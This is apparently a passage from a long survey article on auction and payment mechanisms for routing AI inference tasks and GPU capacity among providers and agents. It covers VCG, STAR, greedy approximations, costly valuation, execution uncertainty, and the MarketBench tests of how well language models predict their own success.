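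*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026), by members of the same group, removes the quality promise from the bid and lets the user set a minimum average quality instead. The platform grades every answer, gradually drops providers that fall short, and sends most queries to the cheapest of the rest at a price that approaches the runner-up's cost. Providers bid their current estimates of their own costs, which they learn over time. If two equally good providers charge 6 and 7 cents per token but have costs of 1 and 4 cents, the user would eventually pay 4 cents instead of 6. If the second provider's cost were 8 cents, the user would pay 8. In these experiments too, the winner's margin over its cost depended heavily on the task and the quality threshold.

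Grading takes many queries because the platform drops a provider only when it is nearly certain that the provider is not good enough. With two providers and a 5% tolerance for error, the margin of uncertainty is 27 percentage points after 100 graded answers and 3.5 after 10,000. Rontogiannis and colleagues recommend the design for large volumes of similar queries that a computer can grade reliably, such as coding tasks with automated tests.

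Where no such test exists, the evaluator may be wrong. In the *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026), a provider's best report is the value of the task times the chance that the evaluator accepts its answer, minus its cost. Suppose a correct answer is worth $10 and two providers each have costs of $2. The first is right 90% of the time, but the evaluator accepts only 80% of its answers, so its score is $6. The second is right 60% of the time, but the evaluator accepts 95% of its answers, so its score is $7.50. The second provider wins with an honest report, even though its work is worth $3 less on average.

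Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, do without bids altogether. Providers post prices per token, but they may secretly run a cheaper model or pad the bill with extra tokens. The user can discipline them only by choosing who gets the next query, and proceeds as follows:

1. Every provider answers a trial batch, and the user works out the average value of the answers minus the amount billed.
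2. The best provider gets most of the remaining queries, on condition that the user's average gain stays close to the runner-up's trial result. If it falls too far below, the provider loses the work.
3. The user sends out some final queries without any checks. The best provider gets a batch as a reward for completing the main phase, and all providers get more of these queries the better and shorter their trial answers were.

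In the last step, providers can use their worst model and bill for the maximum length. The prospect of doing so gives them a reason to be honest in the trial.

If honest service from three providers would be worth 90, 70 and 40 cents per query to the user, the user gets about 70 cents per query under this scheme. The best provider keeps the other 20 cents by cheating a limited amount. Cao and colleagues prove that the user's shortfall per query from the second-best provider's value becomes negligible as the number of queries grows, and that each provider's recommended strategy is approximately dominant. They also prove that no approximately truthful mechanism can guarantee the user any fixed share of the gap between the second-best and best providers' values.

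The simulation ran a million queries with three providers, each choosing among three models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The trial batches took about 4,000 queries per provider. Averaged over its rivals' strategies, the best provider's earnings were higher with the recommended strategy than with any of five alternatives. The simulation drew its answers repeatedly from 2,000 stored results per model on a single kind of graph problem, so it tests the incentives more than the grading.

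The user has to score answers accurately but doesn't need to know which model produced them or how many tokens it really used. This is a considerable advantage because *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that software-only methods of detecting a substituted model were unreliable. The guarantee assumes that the best provider and the runner-up do not collude, although Cao and colleagues note that they may have strong reasons to.

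### Minimising the payment instead of the cost

Under second-price rules, a provider far ahead of its nearest rival keeps the whole difference. A buyer who knows how providers' costs are distributed can recover part of it on average, by sometimes refusing the cheapest provider. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows*, a separate team from Carnegie Mellon, Adelaide and Oxford, apply this idea to jobs made up of connected tasks. Their mechanism, STAR, ranks providers by *virtual cost*,

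φ(c) = c + F(c)/f(c),

where F(c) is the probability that the provider's cost is c or less and f is the probability density. This is the buyer's version of the virtual value that sets the best reserve price in a sale. A rule that buys from a provider when its cost is c must also pay it more when its cost is lower, since it could then pretend that its cost was c. The second term measures that extra expense. As in Myerson's theorem for sales, the average payment equals the average virtual cost of the work bought, so a buyer who wants to pay as little as possible should minimise virtual cost.

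Suppose A's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10, and B's anywhere between $6 and $10. An agent's virtual cost is then twice its actual cost, c, minus its lowest possible cost, which is 2c for A and 2c − 6 for B. If A's cost is $2 and B's is $7, their virtual costs are $4 and $8, so A wins. A would have kept winning up to a cost of $4, so it receives $4, whereas VCG would have paid it $7.

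If A's cost is $5 instead, its virtual cost is $10 and B wins, although B's work costs $2 more. The buyer pays B $8, more than the $7 that VCG would have paid A. The buyer accepts paying more in such cases because the risk of losing the job keeps A's price down in all the others. Over all pairs of costs, the average payment falls from $8.27 to $7.37, while the average cost of the work rises from $4.73 to $5.18.

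In a job with many tasks, a higher report can cost a provider some of its work without costing it everything. STAR therefore pays for each unit of work at the highest report with which the provider would have kept that unit. If a provider reports its true cost b, up to a publicly known limit d, and q(z) is the work it would get by reporting z, it receives

b × q(b) + ∫ q(z) dz, with the integral running from b to d.

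For example, a provider that reports a cost of $2 per million tokens might get 10 million tokens of work. If it would have kept all 10 million with any report up to $3, and 4 million with a report between $3 and $5, it is paid 6 × $3 + 4 × $5 = $38. Under this payment rule, honest reporting is a dominant strategy because a higher report never brings more work.

The limit d also reduces overpayment in chains. If everybody knows that no step in the five-agent chain can cost more than $2, and the buyer rejects higher reports, each agent receives $2 instead of $6 and the total falls from $30 to $10.

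Liu and colleagues compared STAR with a truthful rule that, like VCG, minimises cost. They tested both on 24 artificial workflows with three sets of cost distributions.

| Providers' cost distributions | Reduction in payments | Workflows with a statistically clear saving |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 1.5–3.3% | 2 of 24 |
| Somewhat different shapes | 10.2–10.3% | 24 of 24 |
| Very different shapes | 22.0–31.5% | 24 of 24 |

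STAR saves the buyer money mainly when the buyer knows that providers differ. In one market with very different providers, it cut payments by 27% but raised the cost of the work by 15%. Estimates of the distributions do not have to be exact. When Liu and colleagues misstated the distributions' shapes by up to about 22%, the saving in such a market stayed at about 30%. With evenly spread costs, the saving fell to 0.2–0.3%, too little to distinguish from zero.

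Reporting true costs remains a provider's best strategy in STAR even when the estimates are wrong, because this holds under any fixed ranking rule in which reporting a higher cost never improves a provider's rank. However, STAR is guaranteed the lowest average payment only if the distributions are correct and providers' costs are independent. Providers' costs are likely to rise together if they buy electricity in the same market or rent the same chips.

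In the same tests, accounting for the cost of handovers between providers produced a larger saving, regardless of the payment rule. When one provider takes over from another, it has to read the accumulated text from the start. A method that picked the cheapest provider for each task separately ignored this cost. In a workflow where one task fed a hundred others, including it in the choice cut the cost of the work by 2% when each handover contained 20,000 tokens and by 67% when it contained 320,000.

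In STAR, each provider reports a single number, its cost per unit of work. Everything else has to be public and fixed before the providers report: which of them can do each task, how many tokens each task should take, and how much a provider saves by reusing text it has already processed. If only the provider knows that a task will take twice the expected tokens, or that its model cannot do the task, it can lie about that too, and the proof of truthfulness does not cover such lies.

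## Computing the allocation without losing truthfulness

VCG is truthful only if the operator finds the exact allocation that maximizes reported welfare. With two GPUs and three agents, this takes a minute by hand. With 20 different GPUs and ten agents, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ possible allocations, including those that leave some GPUs unused, and each extra GPU multiplies that number by eleven.

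Computer scientists call this problem *winner determination*. It is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of items and bids, and most researchers believe none exists. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, show that it stays NP-hard even if each agent wants only one bundle. They start with a problem already known to be NP-hard, finding the largest set of points in a network with no lines between them, and turn it into an auction. Each line becomes an item, and each point becomes an agent that bids $1 for all the lines touching it. Two agents conflict exactly when a line joins their points, so finding the best allocation also finds the largest such set.

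VCG adds computation, because the operator has to solve the optimization problem once to choose the allocation and once more for each winner to set their payment.

### What solvers can handle

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and many real auctions are easier to solve. Operators usually write the problem as an integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each bid and a constraint that each item appears in at most one accepted bid. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) calls solving such a program "generally a routine task" for modern software.

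*Learning Structural Hardness for Combinatorial Auctions* (Kang, 2026) timed the commercial solver Gurobi on artificial auctions. Gurobi found the optimum in under a second with 100 items and 500 bids, and in 4.5 seconds with 512 items and 2,000 bids. If 100 agents won in the larger auction, computing the allocation and payments would take about seven and a half minutes, or less if the operator ran several calculations at once. The best neural network tested took only 2.4 milliseconds, but its allocations fell 45% short of the optimum.

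Some auctions are much harder to solve. *GraphBU* (2026) gives solvers 1,000 seconds per test auction and compares how far they are from a proven optimum when time runs out.

### Bidding languages

Agents also need a way to state their values without listing every possible bundle. Nisan's *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions* compares several *bidding languages*, all built from atomic bids, each naming a bundle and a price, such as $10 for A and B together. An agent making an OR bid lists atomic bids and agrees to take any number of them that share no items, while an agent making an XOR bid agrees to take at most one.

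OR bids are short but cannot express substitutes. An agent that needs only one GPU and would pay $7.50 for either A or B cannot safely place an OR bid of $7.50 on each, because it might win both. XOR bids can express any values but may be very long. If an agent values each of 20 GPUs at $1 regardless of what else it gets, it needs 20 atomic bids with OR and more than a million with XOR.

*Phantom items* combine the advantages of both. The agent that needs one GPU adds the same invented item to each of its bids, offering $7.50 for A and the phantom, and $7.50 for B and the phantom. There is only one phantom, so the operator can accept only one of the bids, and the solver treats the phantom like any other item. Nisan proved that OR bids with phantom items can concisely express everything that the other languages he studied can.

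An agent that needs any 10 of 20 GPUs would still have to list 184,756 bundles in an XOR bid. If the machines are identical, the operator can let the agent bid for a quantity instead. Language models can help with less regular needs. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) tested designs in which a language model questioned bidders in ordinary language and bid on their behalf. The best design reached approximately efficient allocations with a fifth of the questions that classical methods needed.

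Asking questions in rounds can weaken the guarantee of truthfulness, because an agent can make its later answers depend on what the others said earlier. Honesty may then be best only if the others also answer consistently with some set of values. When resources are substitutes for every agent, a manageable number of questions is enough to find the optimal allocation. Even for such agents, *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) proves that, under standard conditions on payments, no deterministic auction with manageable communication can both make honesty best whatever the others do and guarantee a fixed share of the best possible welfare.

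### How a good approximation breaks truthfulness

An operator short of time may approximate the optimal allocation. A *greedy* rule goes through the bids from highest to lowest and accepts each one that doesn't conflict with those already accepted. In the two-GPU auction, agent 1 bids $10 for both GPUs, agent 2 bids $6 for A and agent 3 bids $7 for B. The greedy rule gives both GPUs to agent 1, so welfare is $10 instead of the optimal $13.

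Suppose the operator applies the VCG payment formula to greedy allocations. Without agent 1, the greedy rule would give the others $13 of value, and with agent 1 they get nothing. Agent 1 therefore pays $13 for GPUs it values at $10. It would still win and pay $13 with any report above $7, so it should report less than $7. Agent 2 then gets A, agent 3 gets B, and agent 1 pays nothing.

This lie raises welfare to $13. VCG payments tie an agent's gain to total welfare, so an agent profits when its lie leads a poor algorithm to a better allocation. Agent 2 could do the same by reporting $11. The greedy rule would serve agent 2 first and then give B to agent 3, and agent 2 would pay $3 for a GPU worth $6 to it.

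Whether such a lie helps an agent depends on the other agents' bids, so agents once again have to forecast them. If agent 1 reports $6 and agent 2 has not entered the auction, agent 3 wins and welfare is $7. If agent 1 had reported honestly, it would have won both GPUs for $7 and gained $3.

Stopping an exact solver early causes the same problem. Even a small error matters, because each VCG payment is the difference between two large totals. Suppose the best possible welfare is $10,000 and the chosen allocation falls 1% short. If the operator exactly calculates the best welfare without each agent, a winner with a $50 value must pay at least $100.

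### Charging the lowest winning bid

Lehmann and colleagues keep a greedy rule but change the ranking and the payments. They rank bids by the amount divided by the square root of the number of items in the bundle. Agent 1's score is 10/√2, or about 7.07, against 7 for agent 3 and 6 for agent 2, so agent 1 still wins. It pays its *critical value*, the lowest bid with which it would have won, which is 7√2, or about $9.90.

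An agent that wants only one bundle does best by reporting honestly, for the same reason as in a second-price auction. It cannot lower its price by asking for extra items, because a larger bundle ranks lower, and it gains nothing by asking for fewer, because a smaller bundle is worthless to it. The proof works for any rule under which offering more money for fewer items never turns a winning bid into a losing one, as long as winners pay their critical values and losers pay nothing.

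The square root is a compromise between ranking bids by total price and ranking them by price per unit. Suppose 100 GPUs are for sale. If the operator ranks bids by total price, a bid of $1.01 for all 100 beats a hundred bids of $1 for one GPU each. If it ranks them by price per GPU, a bid of $1.01 for one GPU beats a bid of $100 for all 100. Either ranking can lose about 99% of welfare. With the square root, a bid for all 100 GPUs has to exceed $10 to beat the hundred $1 bids.

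With k items, this ranking achieves at least 1/√k of the best possible welfare, which is 71% for two GPUs and 10% for 100. Lehmann and colleagues also show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a substantially better share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

Typical results are much better. In Kang's tests, a greedy rule that ranks bids by total price lost about 1% of welfare on unstructured auctions. It lost 4% to 59% on auctions in which large bids blocked several smaller ones that were together worth more, as agent 1's bid does.

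Truthfulness fails when an agent wants more than one bundle. Suppose an agent values either of two GPUs, A and B, at $10 and the pair at $23, and a rival bids $12 for A. If the agent reports its true values, it wins the pair for $12√2, or about $16.97, and gains $6.03. If it instead reports only $16 for the pair, the rival gets A, and the agent gets B for free and gains $10.

Lehmann and colleagues proved that no payment rule can repair this. In the example, the greedy rule gives the agent the pair whenever it reports more than $16.97 for it, even though the agent could have B alone. Honest reporting is always in the agent's interest only if the difference in price between the pair and B equals the extra value of the pair at that threshold. That difference has to be $16.97 if B alone is worth nothing to the agent, and $6.97 if B is worth $10. The prices cannot depend on the agent's own reports,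 since the agent would then report whatever made them lowest, so the same difference would have to equal both amounts.

### Optimising exactly over fewer allocations

Another repair works for agents that want any number of bundles. The operator decides in advance which allocations it will consider, finds the best one exactly, and charges VCG payments calculated over the same set. Such a rule is called *maximal in range*, and it is truthful because it is VCG with fewer permitted outcomes.

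The simplest version gives everything to one agent. In the two-GPU auction, agent 1 wins and pays $7, the most that either rival would pay for the pair. Welfare is again $10. An operator with 100 GPUs could instead sell them in ten racks of ten. Each agent would then value 1,023 possible bundles rather than about 10³⁰, but an agent that needs 11 GPUs would have to take 20.

Qiu and Weinberg (2024), in *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees*, improve on fixed racks by considering many ways of dividing the items and letting each agent receive groups from any one of them. With m items, this guarantees a share of the best possible welfare on the order of (log m)/m, and they prove that no maximal-in-range rule with polynomial communication can do better for unrestricted values. Algorithms that don't have to be truthful can guarantee about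 1/√m. For identical machines, *Amplified Hardness of Approximation for VCG-Based Mechanisms* (2009) credits Dobzinski and Nisan with a maximal-in-range rule that always achieves at least half the best possible welfare.

*Inference Auctions* (2026) applies the approach to users' requests to an AI model. It arranges the requests in a tree and considers only schedules that finish one branch before starting the next. Among these schedules, sorting the branches by average bid gives the best one. An efficient algorithm then calculates all the VCG payments without rerunning the auction for each user.

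An operator cannot avoid the drawback of restricting the range while keeping the VCG formula. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) proves that an approximate rule with VCG payments can be truthful only if it is maximal in range, except possibly for a negligible set of values. The greedy rule is not maximal in range. It gives A to agent 2 and B to agent 3 when their bids are high enough, so that allocation is in its range, but it did not choose that allocation when it was the best one.

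They also proved that any such truthful rule that falls short of the optimum will sometimes deny an item to the only agent that wants it. For example, if agent 1 leaves the two-GPU auction, the rule that gives everything to one agent awards both GPUs to agent 3. GPU A then sits idle, because agent 2 is the only remaining agent with a use for it.

The result for buying work is worse, because a truthful rule of this kind that is not optimal can be arbitrarily far from the optimum. Suppose a buyer considers only agents that can do a job alone. If the only such agent has a cost of $1,000, the buyer will hire it even when a chain of five specialists could do it for $5.

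### Posting prices in advance

Instead of using the VCG formula, the operator can post a price for each item and let agents arrive one at a time and buy what they like. This is truthful because no agent's report affects the prices it faces. At $5.50 per GPU, agent 1 would not buy the pair, agents 2 and 3 would each buy one, and welfare would be $13. At $4.50, agent 1 would buy both if it arrived first.

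The operator therefore needs to know roughly what the items are worth. Rubinstein and Singla (2026) show in *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* how to learn randomised prices that achieve nearly half the best possible welfare on average. The number of past sets of values needed grows only with log log m, which hardly increases as the number of items, m, grows. Without this data, their method still guarantees a share of the best possible welfare on the order of 1/log log m.

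These results cover only agents that don't need combinations of items, so neither guarantee applies to agent 1, which has no use for a single GPU. When the prices come from past data, the results also assume that agents' values are independent.

### Can agents find the profitable lie?

Nisan and Ronen suggest keeping a good but imperfect algorithm and relying on the agents' limited ability to find lies that help them. An agent that knows of no situation where lying would help has no reason to lie. They call honesty *feasibly dominant* for such an agent.

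Their *second-chance mechanism* is meant to preserve this even when an agent finds a useful lie. Each agent reports its values and may also submit an *appeal*, a program that suggests different inputs for the algorithm. The operator runs the algorithm on the original reports and on each suggestion, then keeps the allocation with the highest welfare according to the original reports. Agent 1 could honestly report $10 and submit an appeal that suggests running the greedy rule with a bid of $6 instead. The operator would then find the $13 allocation, and agent 1 would pay nothing.

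Bosshard and Seuken (2020) show in *The Cost of Simple Bidding in Combinatorial Auctions* that an agent that wants a single item must, in the worst case, bid on exponentially many bundles to manipulate the auction optimally. They studied first-price auctions and auctions whose payments are as close as possible to VCG payments within the core. Their result gives some support to the idea that profitable lies can be hard for agents to find.

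However, an agent can profit from a lie without finding the best one. Agent 1 could find its lie by running the greedy rule on a few possible bids, given a reasonable guess about its rivals' bids. Nisan and Ronen themselves warn that manipulations that are hard to compute in the worst case may be easy in typical cases.

Current agents can find some of these lies. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested language models in markets that match participants without money, and told them everyone's preferences. Under the Boston mechanism, a simple rule known to reward strategic misreporting, agents that misreported got better matches. Under a more complicated rule called EADA, misreporting often left them worse off, even where a profitable lie should have been possible. The results do not show whether the agents misunderstood the rule or reasoned too elaborately.

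An agent can also learn a bidding strategy by practice instead of working it out from the rules. *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains bidders against copies of themselves until their strategies approach an equilibrium. A firm that knows the operator's algorithm could train its agent this way before the auction opens. Agents' limited computing power is therefore weak protection against untruthful bidding in a plain approximate VCG auction, and it gets weaker as agents improve.

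The second-chance mechanism is more robust, because an agent that searches well can submit better appeals, which raise welfare. An agent might still understand the others' appeals well enough to profit from a lie that changes their output. Nisan and Ronen did not know whether this would happen in practice. The operator also has to run every agent's appeal program under a time limit, and a tight limit may rule out the appeal an agent needs.

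An operator can search for profitable lies before opening the auction. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) describes a suitable test for simulated electricity markets, which fixes every agent's strategy except one, retrains that agent to maximise its own profit, and measures how much it gains. A clear gain reveals a weakness, but finding no gain may only mean that the search was poor.

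*Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* reports a simpler test, in which agents multiplied all their values by factors from 0.5 to 1.3. Under VCG, no factor improved the agents' average outcome. In a market that adjusted prices until supply met demand, agents gained by misreporting when they competed for scarce capacity.

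## Checking what the agents know about their own values

The proofs so far assume that each agent knows what a resource is worth to it, or what a task would cost it. Real agents often have only an estimate. This can be harmless, or it can remove the main advantage of a truthful auction, depending on what the agent doesn't know and whether anyone else does.

### Uncertain values

Suppose a GPU hour is worth $10 to agent A if a new dataset turns out to be usable, and nothing otherwise. The two outcomes are equally likely, and A will find out which is true only after the auction. If A is risk-neutral, it gains $5 − p on average by winning at price p, just as if the hour were certain to be worth $5. It should therefore bid $5 in a second-price auction, whatever its rivals bid. Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2007) prove in *Valuation Uncertainty and Imperfect Introspection in Second-Price Auctions*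 that a risk-neutral agent should always bid its expected value in such an auction, provided that it learns nothing new about that value from winning.

*Issues in Computational Vickrey Auctions* (Sandholm, 2000) is credited with showing that bidding the expected value is not best for a risk-averse agent. Such an agent would not pay $5 for an even chance of $10, so it bids less than $5. It still does not have to predict its rivals' bids, because its best bid is the highest price at which it would accept the gamble.

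The hour can still go to the wrong agent. If agent B's value is certain to be $4, A wins with its $5 bid, but half the time A has no use for the hour and B would have used it. Giving the hour to A was the best choice given what the agents knew, and the auction can do better only if A learns more about its own value before bidding.

### Values that cost effort to learn

Suppose A can spend $1 on a test that shows whether the dataset is usable. After the test, A bids $10 if the dataset is usable and zero otherwise. Let p be the highest rival bid. Without the test, A gains 5 − p on average if p is below $5, and nothing otherwise. With the test, A pays $1 and has an even chance of gaining 10 − p.

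| Highest rival bid | A's average gain without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $4.00 | $3.50 |
| $4 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| $7 | $0 | $0.50 |
| $9 | $0 | −$0.50 |

The test is worth its cost only if p is between $2 and $8. Below $2, the hour is so cheap that A should buy it without testing the dataset. Above $8, even a usable dataset would leave too little profit to justify the test.

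A therefore has to forecast its rivals' bids to decide whether to run the test, although choosing a bid is still easy. *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions* (Larson and Sandholm, 2001) shows that agents no longer have dominant strategies in second-price or VCG auctions when they must spend resources to learn their values.

Larson and Sandholm also show that an agent may pay to work out a rival's value. Suppose B's value is equally likely to be $5 or $9, and B knows which. If A always runs its $1 test, it gains 50 cents on average. If A first spends 10 cents to work out B's value, and then tests only when that value is $5, it gains 65 cents on average. They assume that agents have access to one another's algorithms, which may be realistic for agents built on the same few models.

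When several agents face this choice, each would prefer the others to do the testing. Thompson and Leyton-Brown analyse two agents in A's position, whose values are independent. The results for a $10 prize and a $1 test are as follows.

| Who tests | Tester's average gain | Non-tester's average gain | Seller's revenue | Welfare after testing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
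| One | $1.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $6.50 |
| Both | $1.50 each | – | $2.50 | $5.50 |

The best outcome is for exactly one agent to test. This is also an equilibrium because, under the second-price rule, an agent's gain from testing always equals the change in total welfare. If neither is testing, the first to start gains $1.50, and total welfare rises by the same amount. If the second agent then tests as well, it loses $1, and total welfare also falls by $1. Thompson and Leyton-Brown credit Bergemann and Välimäki (2002) with the general result that VCG gives agents the right incentive to investigate when their values are independent and each can learn only about its own.

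The agents must still decide who tests. If they cannot coordinate, each tests 60% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium, and average welfare falls to $5.90. The operator could pick the tester, but in this example that would cut its revenue from $2.90 to $2.50. With three or more such agents, exactly two test in any equilibrium without randomising, and the rest bid $5 without testing. Other auctions have worse equilibria. Larson and Sandholm (2003) found that the ratio of selfish bidders' computing costs to the social optimum has no upper limit in the worst case.

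An ascending auction helps an agent decide whether to investigate its own value. Suppose an agent knows only that its value is between $3 and $8. It can bid up to $3 without investigating, and it can also leave without investigating if the price passes $8. In a sealed auction, it has to decide whether to investigate before it bids. In *Optimal Auction Design for Agents with Hard Valuation Problems*, Parkes (2000) simulated agents that initially knew only that their values lay between 0 and 10. Each round of investigation cost 0.1 and narrowed the range by 30%. The ascending auction performed best with up to about 70 agents. With more than ten, the agents in the sealed second-price auction spent more on investigation than they earned in profit.

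With more than about 70 agents, offering the item at a fixed price to one agent at a time worked best. An agent that knows the price is $5 can tell whether its test is worth running. Parkes suggests publishing past clearing prices for the same reason.

The usual kind of auction, which asks agents only for their values and leaves the investigating to them, cannot remove the problem completely. Larson and Sandholm (2004) prove in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* that if the agents' actions affect the outcome at all, such an auction cannot both keep agents from investigating one another and remove every reason to misreport. An operator can still make investigation cheaper. If a free trial run lets A check its dataset, A bids its true value and doesn't need to make a forecast.

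### Agents that may fail at the task

An agent that sells work may know its costs but not whether it will succeed. Suppose a buyer values a finished task at $10. Agent A can attempt it for $1 and succeeds half the time, while agent B can attempt it for $3 and succeeds 90% of the time. Each bears its cost even if it fails. Hiring A creates average welfare of 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4, and hiring B creates 0.9 × $10 − $3 = $6, so B should get the task.

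The proof that VCG is truthful fails when the buyer extends the auction in the obvious way, by asking each agent for its chance of success as well as its cost. The buyer pays the winner the expected value of its work minus the welfare available from the best alternative, so the winner's own report enters its payment. With honest reports, B wins, receives $9 − $4 = $5 and gains $2. But if A claims a 95% chance of success, hiring it appears to create $8.50 of welfare, so A wins. A receives $9.50 − $6 = $3.50 and gains $2.50, while actual welfare falls from $6 to $4.

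Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, fix this by waiting for the outcome. Let V be the value of the finished task and W the welfare that the best other agent offers, according to its report. The winner receives

V − W if it succeeds, and −W if it fails.

A negative payment is a fine. In the example, the rule works out as follows.

| Winner | Payment for success | Payment for failure | Average payment | Average gain after costs |
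|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, reporting honestly | $6 | −$4 | $5 | $2 |
| A, claiming 95% | $4 | −$6 | −$1 | −$2 |

If an agent's true chance of success is p and its true cost is c, it gains pV − c − W on average by winning. This is positive only if hiring the agent creates more welfare than the best alternative. The agent's report affects whether it wins but not what it then receives, so honesty is again a dominant strategy. The agent also has no reason to take the job and then not try. B, for example, would save $3 by skipping the work but lose an average of $9 in payments.

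The buyer keeps W, which is $4 when B wins, whether the winner succeeds or fails. B bears all the risk, so it needs at least $4 available to cover a fine, and the proof requires B to be risk-neutral. Porter and colleagues point out that the fines can be large, but a rule without fines would not work in general. If attempts cost nothing and nobody pays for failing, every agent does best to claim it is certain to succeed.

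Jobs with dependent steps are harder because if one agent writes code and another tests it, the tester may never get to start. Porter and colleagues prove that no rule for such jobs can be truthful and efficient while protecting both honest agents and the buyer from losses. They offer a weaker rule, based on what all the agents complete, that makes honesty the best choice for each agent if the others are honest too.

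### Honest agents that overrate themselves

A payment rule can give an agent a reason to report its belief, but it cannot make the belief correct. Paying on completion therefore does not help if A sincerely but wrongly believes its chance of completing the task is 95%. A expects to gain $2.50 by winning, so it reports what it believes and gets the task. It loses $2 on average, and welfare is $4 instead of $6, just as if it had lied. The buyer loses nothing because the fines cover it, but the task still goes to the wrong agent.

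In *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014) call this a serious drawback of Porter's rule. An agent and a buyer may also disagree about what counts as success. In their example, a company thinks the film images it renders are good enough, but the studio disagrees. They therefore combine the agent's estimate with those of others who have dealt with it. If A claims a 95% chance of success and two past clients estimate 50% and 45%, the plain average is 63%. Hiring A then appears to create $5.33 of welfare, so B wins with $6.

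This requires past clients to report honestly as well. Ramchurn and colleagues use payments that also depend on whether the task succeeds. They prove that honesty is an agent's best strategy under these payments, but only if the agent takes the others' estimates at face value. The computation is also harder. Their program took up to a minute to assign six tasks among 50 agents, and hours for eight tasks among 70.

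### How well AI agents predict their own success

An auction is very useful if agents know which tasks they can do. Suppose a task is worth $10, a cheap agent costs $1 per attempt and solves half of such tasks, and a better agent costs $3 per attempt and solves 80%, independently of the first. Always hiring the better agent creates $5 of welfare on average, and so does always hiring both. If each agent knows in advance whether it can solve the task, the buyer can hire the cheap agent when it can, the better one when only that one can, and neither when both would fail. This raises average welfare to $7.30.

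*MarketBench*, published in April 2026, uses a model of this kind to explain what markets could add, then tests whether language models have the self-knowledge it requires. It uses 93 problems from real software projects, each with automated tests to check solutions. Before attempting each problem, six language models read its description and estimated their chance of solving it in one attempt and the number of tokens they would use.

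| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success | Tokens predicted | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

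The six models were about equally good at the problems, but their estimates of their own ability differed widely. Gemini was overconfident, and the three GPT models were underconfident. All six underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of 31.

A model's average forecast can be right even if its forecasts for individual problems are useless, so *MarketBench* also scored the forecasts problem by problem. It compared each model with a baseline that forecasts that model's overall success rate for every problem. Only the two Claude models beat the baseline, and only slightly. The other four did worse than the baseline.

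*MarketBench* then turned the forecasts into bids. Each model bid alone against a random maximum price between $0 and $1. If its bid was lower, it got the task at that maximum price, so bidding its true break-even price was the best strategy. With a $2 penalty for failure, that price is

[token cost + $2 × (1 − p)] / p,

where p is the model's stated chance of success. Small differences in confidence have a large effect. Leaving out token costs, a stated chance of 92.9% gives a bid of 15 cents, while 63.2% gives $1.16, which can never win. GPT-5.2's actual success rate of 80.6% would have given 48 cents.

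| Model | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

The overconfident model earned the most because it could solve about four in five problems and bid low enough to win most of them. The same confidence would have lost it money on harder problems. GPT-5.2 could solve just as many problems but lost nearly every auction because it bid too high.

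One simple remedy was to give the model, before each forecast, a summary of its record on the other problems, including its success rate and its usual error. This raised the average stated chance of success across the six models from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%. But average profit fell from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task, and the forecasts were still slightly worse than quoting the overall success rate for every problem. The forecasts now reflected the models' average success rate, which an operator could look up without an auction, but they still did not show which problems the models would fail.

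In a separate trial, the six models bid for 50 of the problems, and a different model made a second attempt if the first failed. They solved 29, while GPT-5.2 working alone solved 24. A repeat of the same auction solved only 23, partly because Gemini bid aggressively and won problems it then failed to solve. Having a single model assign the work without bids led to 27 solved problems, and an auction in which bidders received their own track records led to 28. The two runs of the same auction differed by six problems, so none of these differences shows that bidding helps or hurts.

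The models' tools mattered more. GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the same 50 problems when it could run tests and revise its work. All six models date from 2025, so current agents' errors may differ in size.

### Correcting the reports

The operator can also correct the forecasts. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, built a system that breaks a question into steps and auctions each step to a language model. Each model outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. The system adjusts this number according to how often the model was right on similar public test questions when it gave the same confidence. It then subtracts a penalty for cost and picks the model with the highest score.

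The correction was often large. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 22 percentage points to 2 for one version of Grok 4.1, and from 18 to 10 for a Qwen model that handles images. The table compares the auction's accuracy on five sets of questions with that of the single model Zhou and colleagues used as a baseline.

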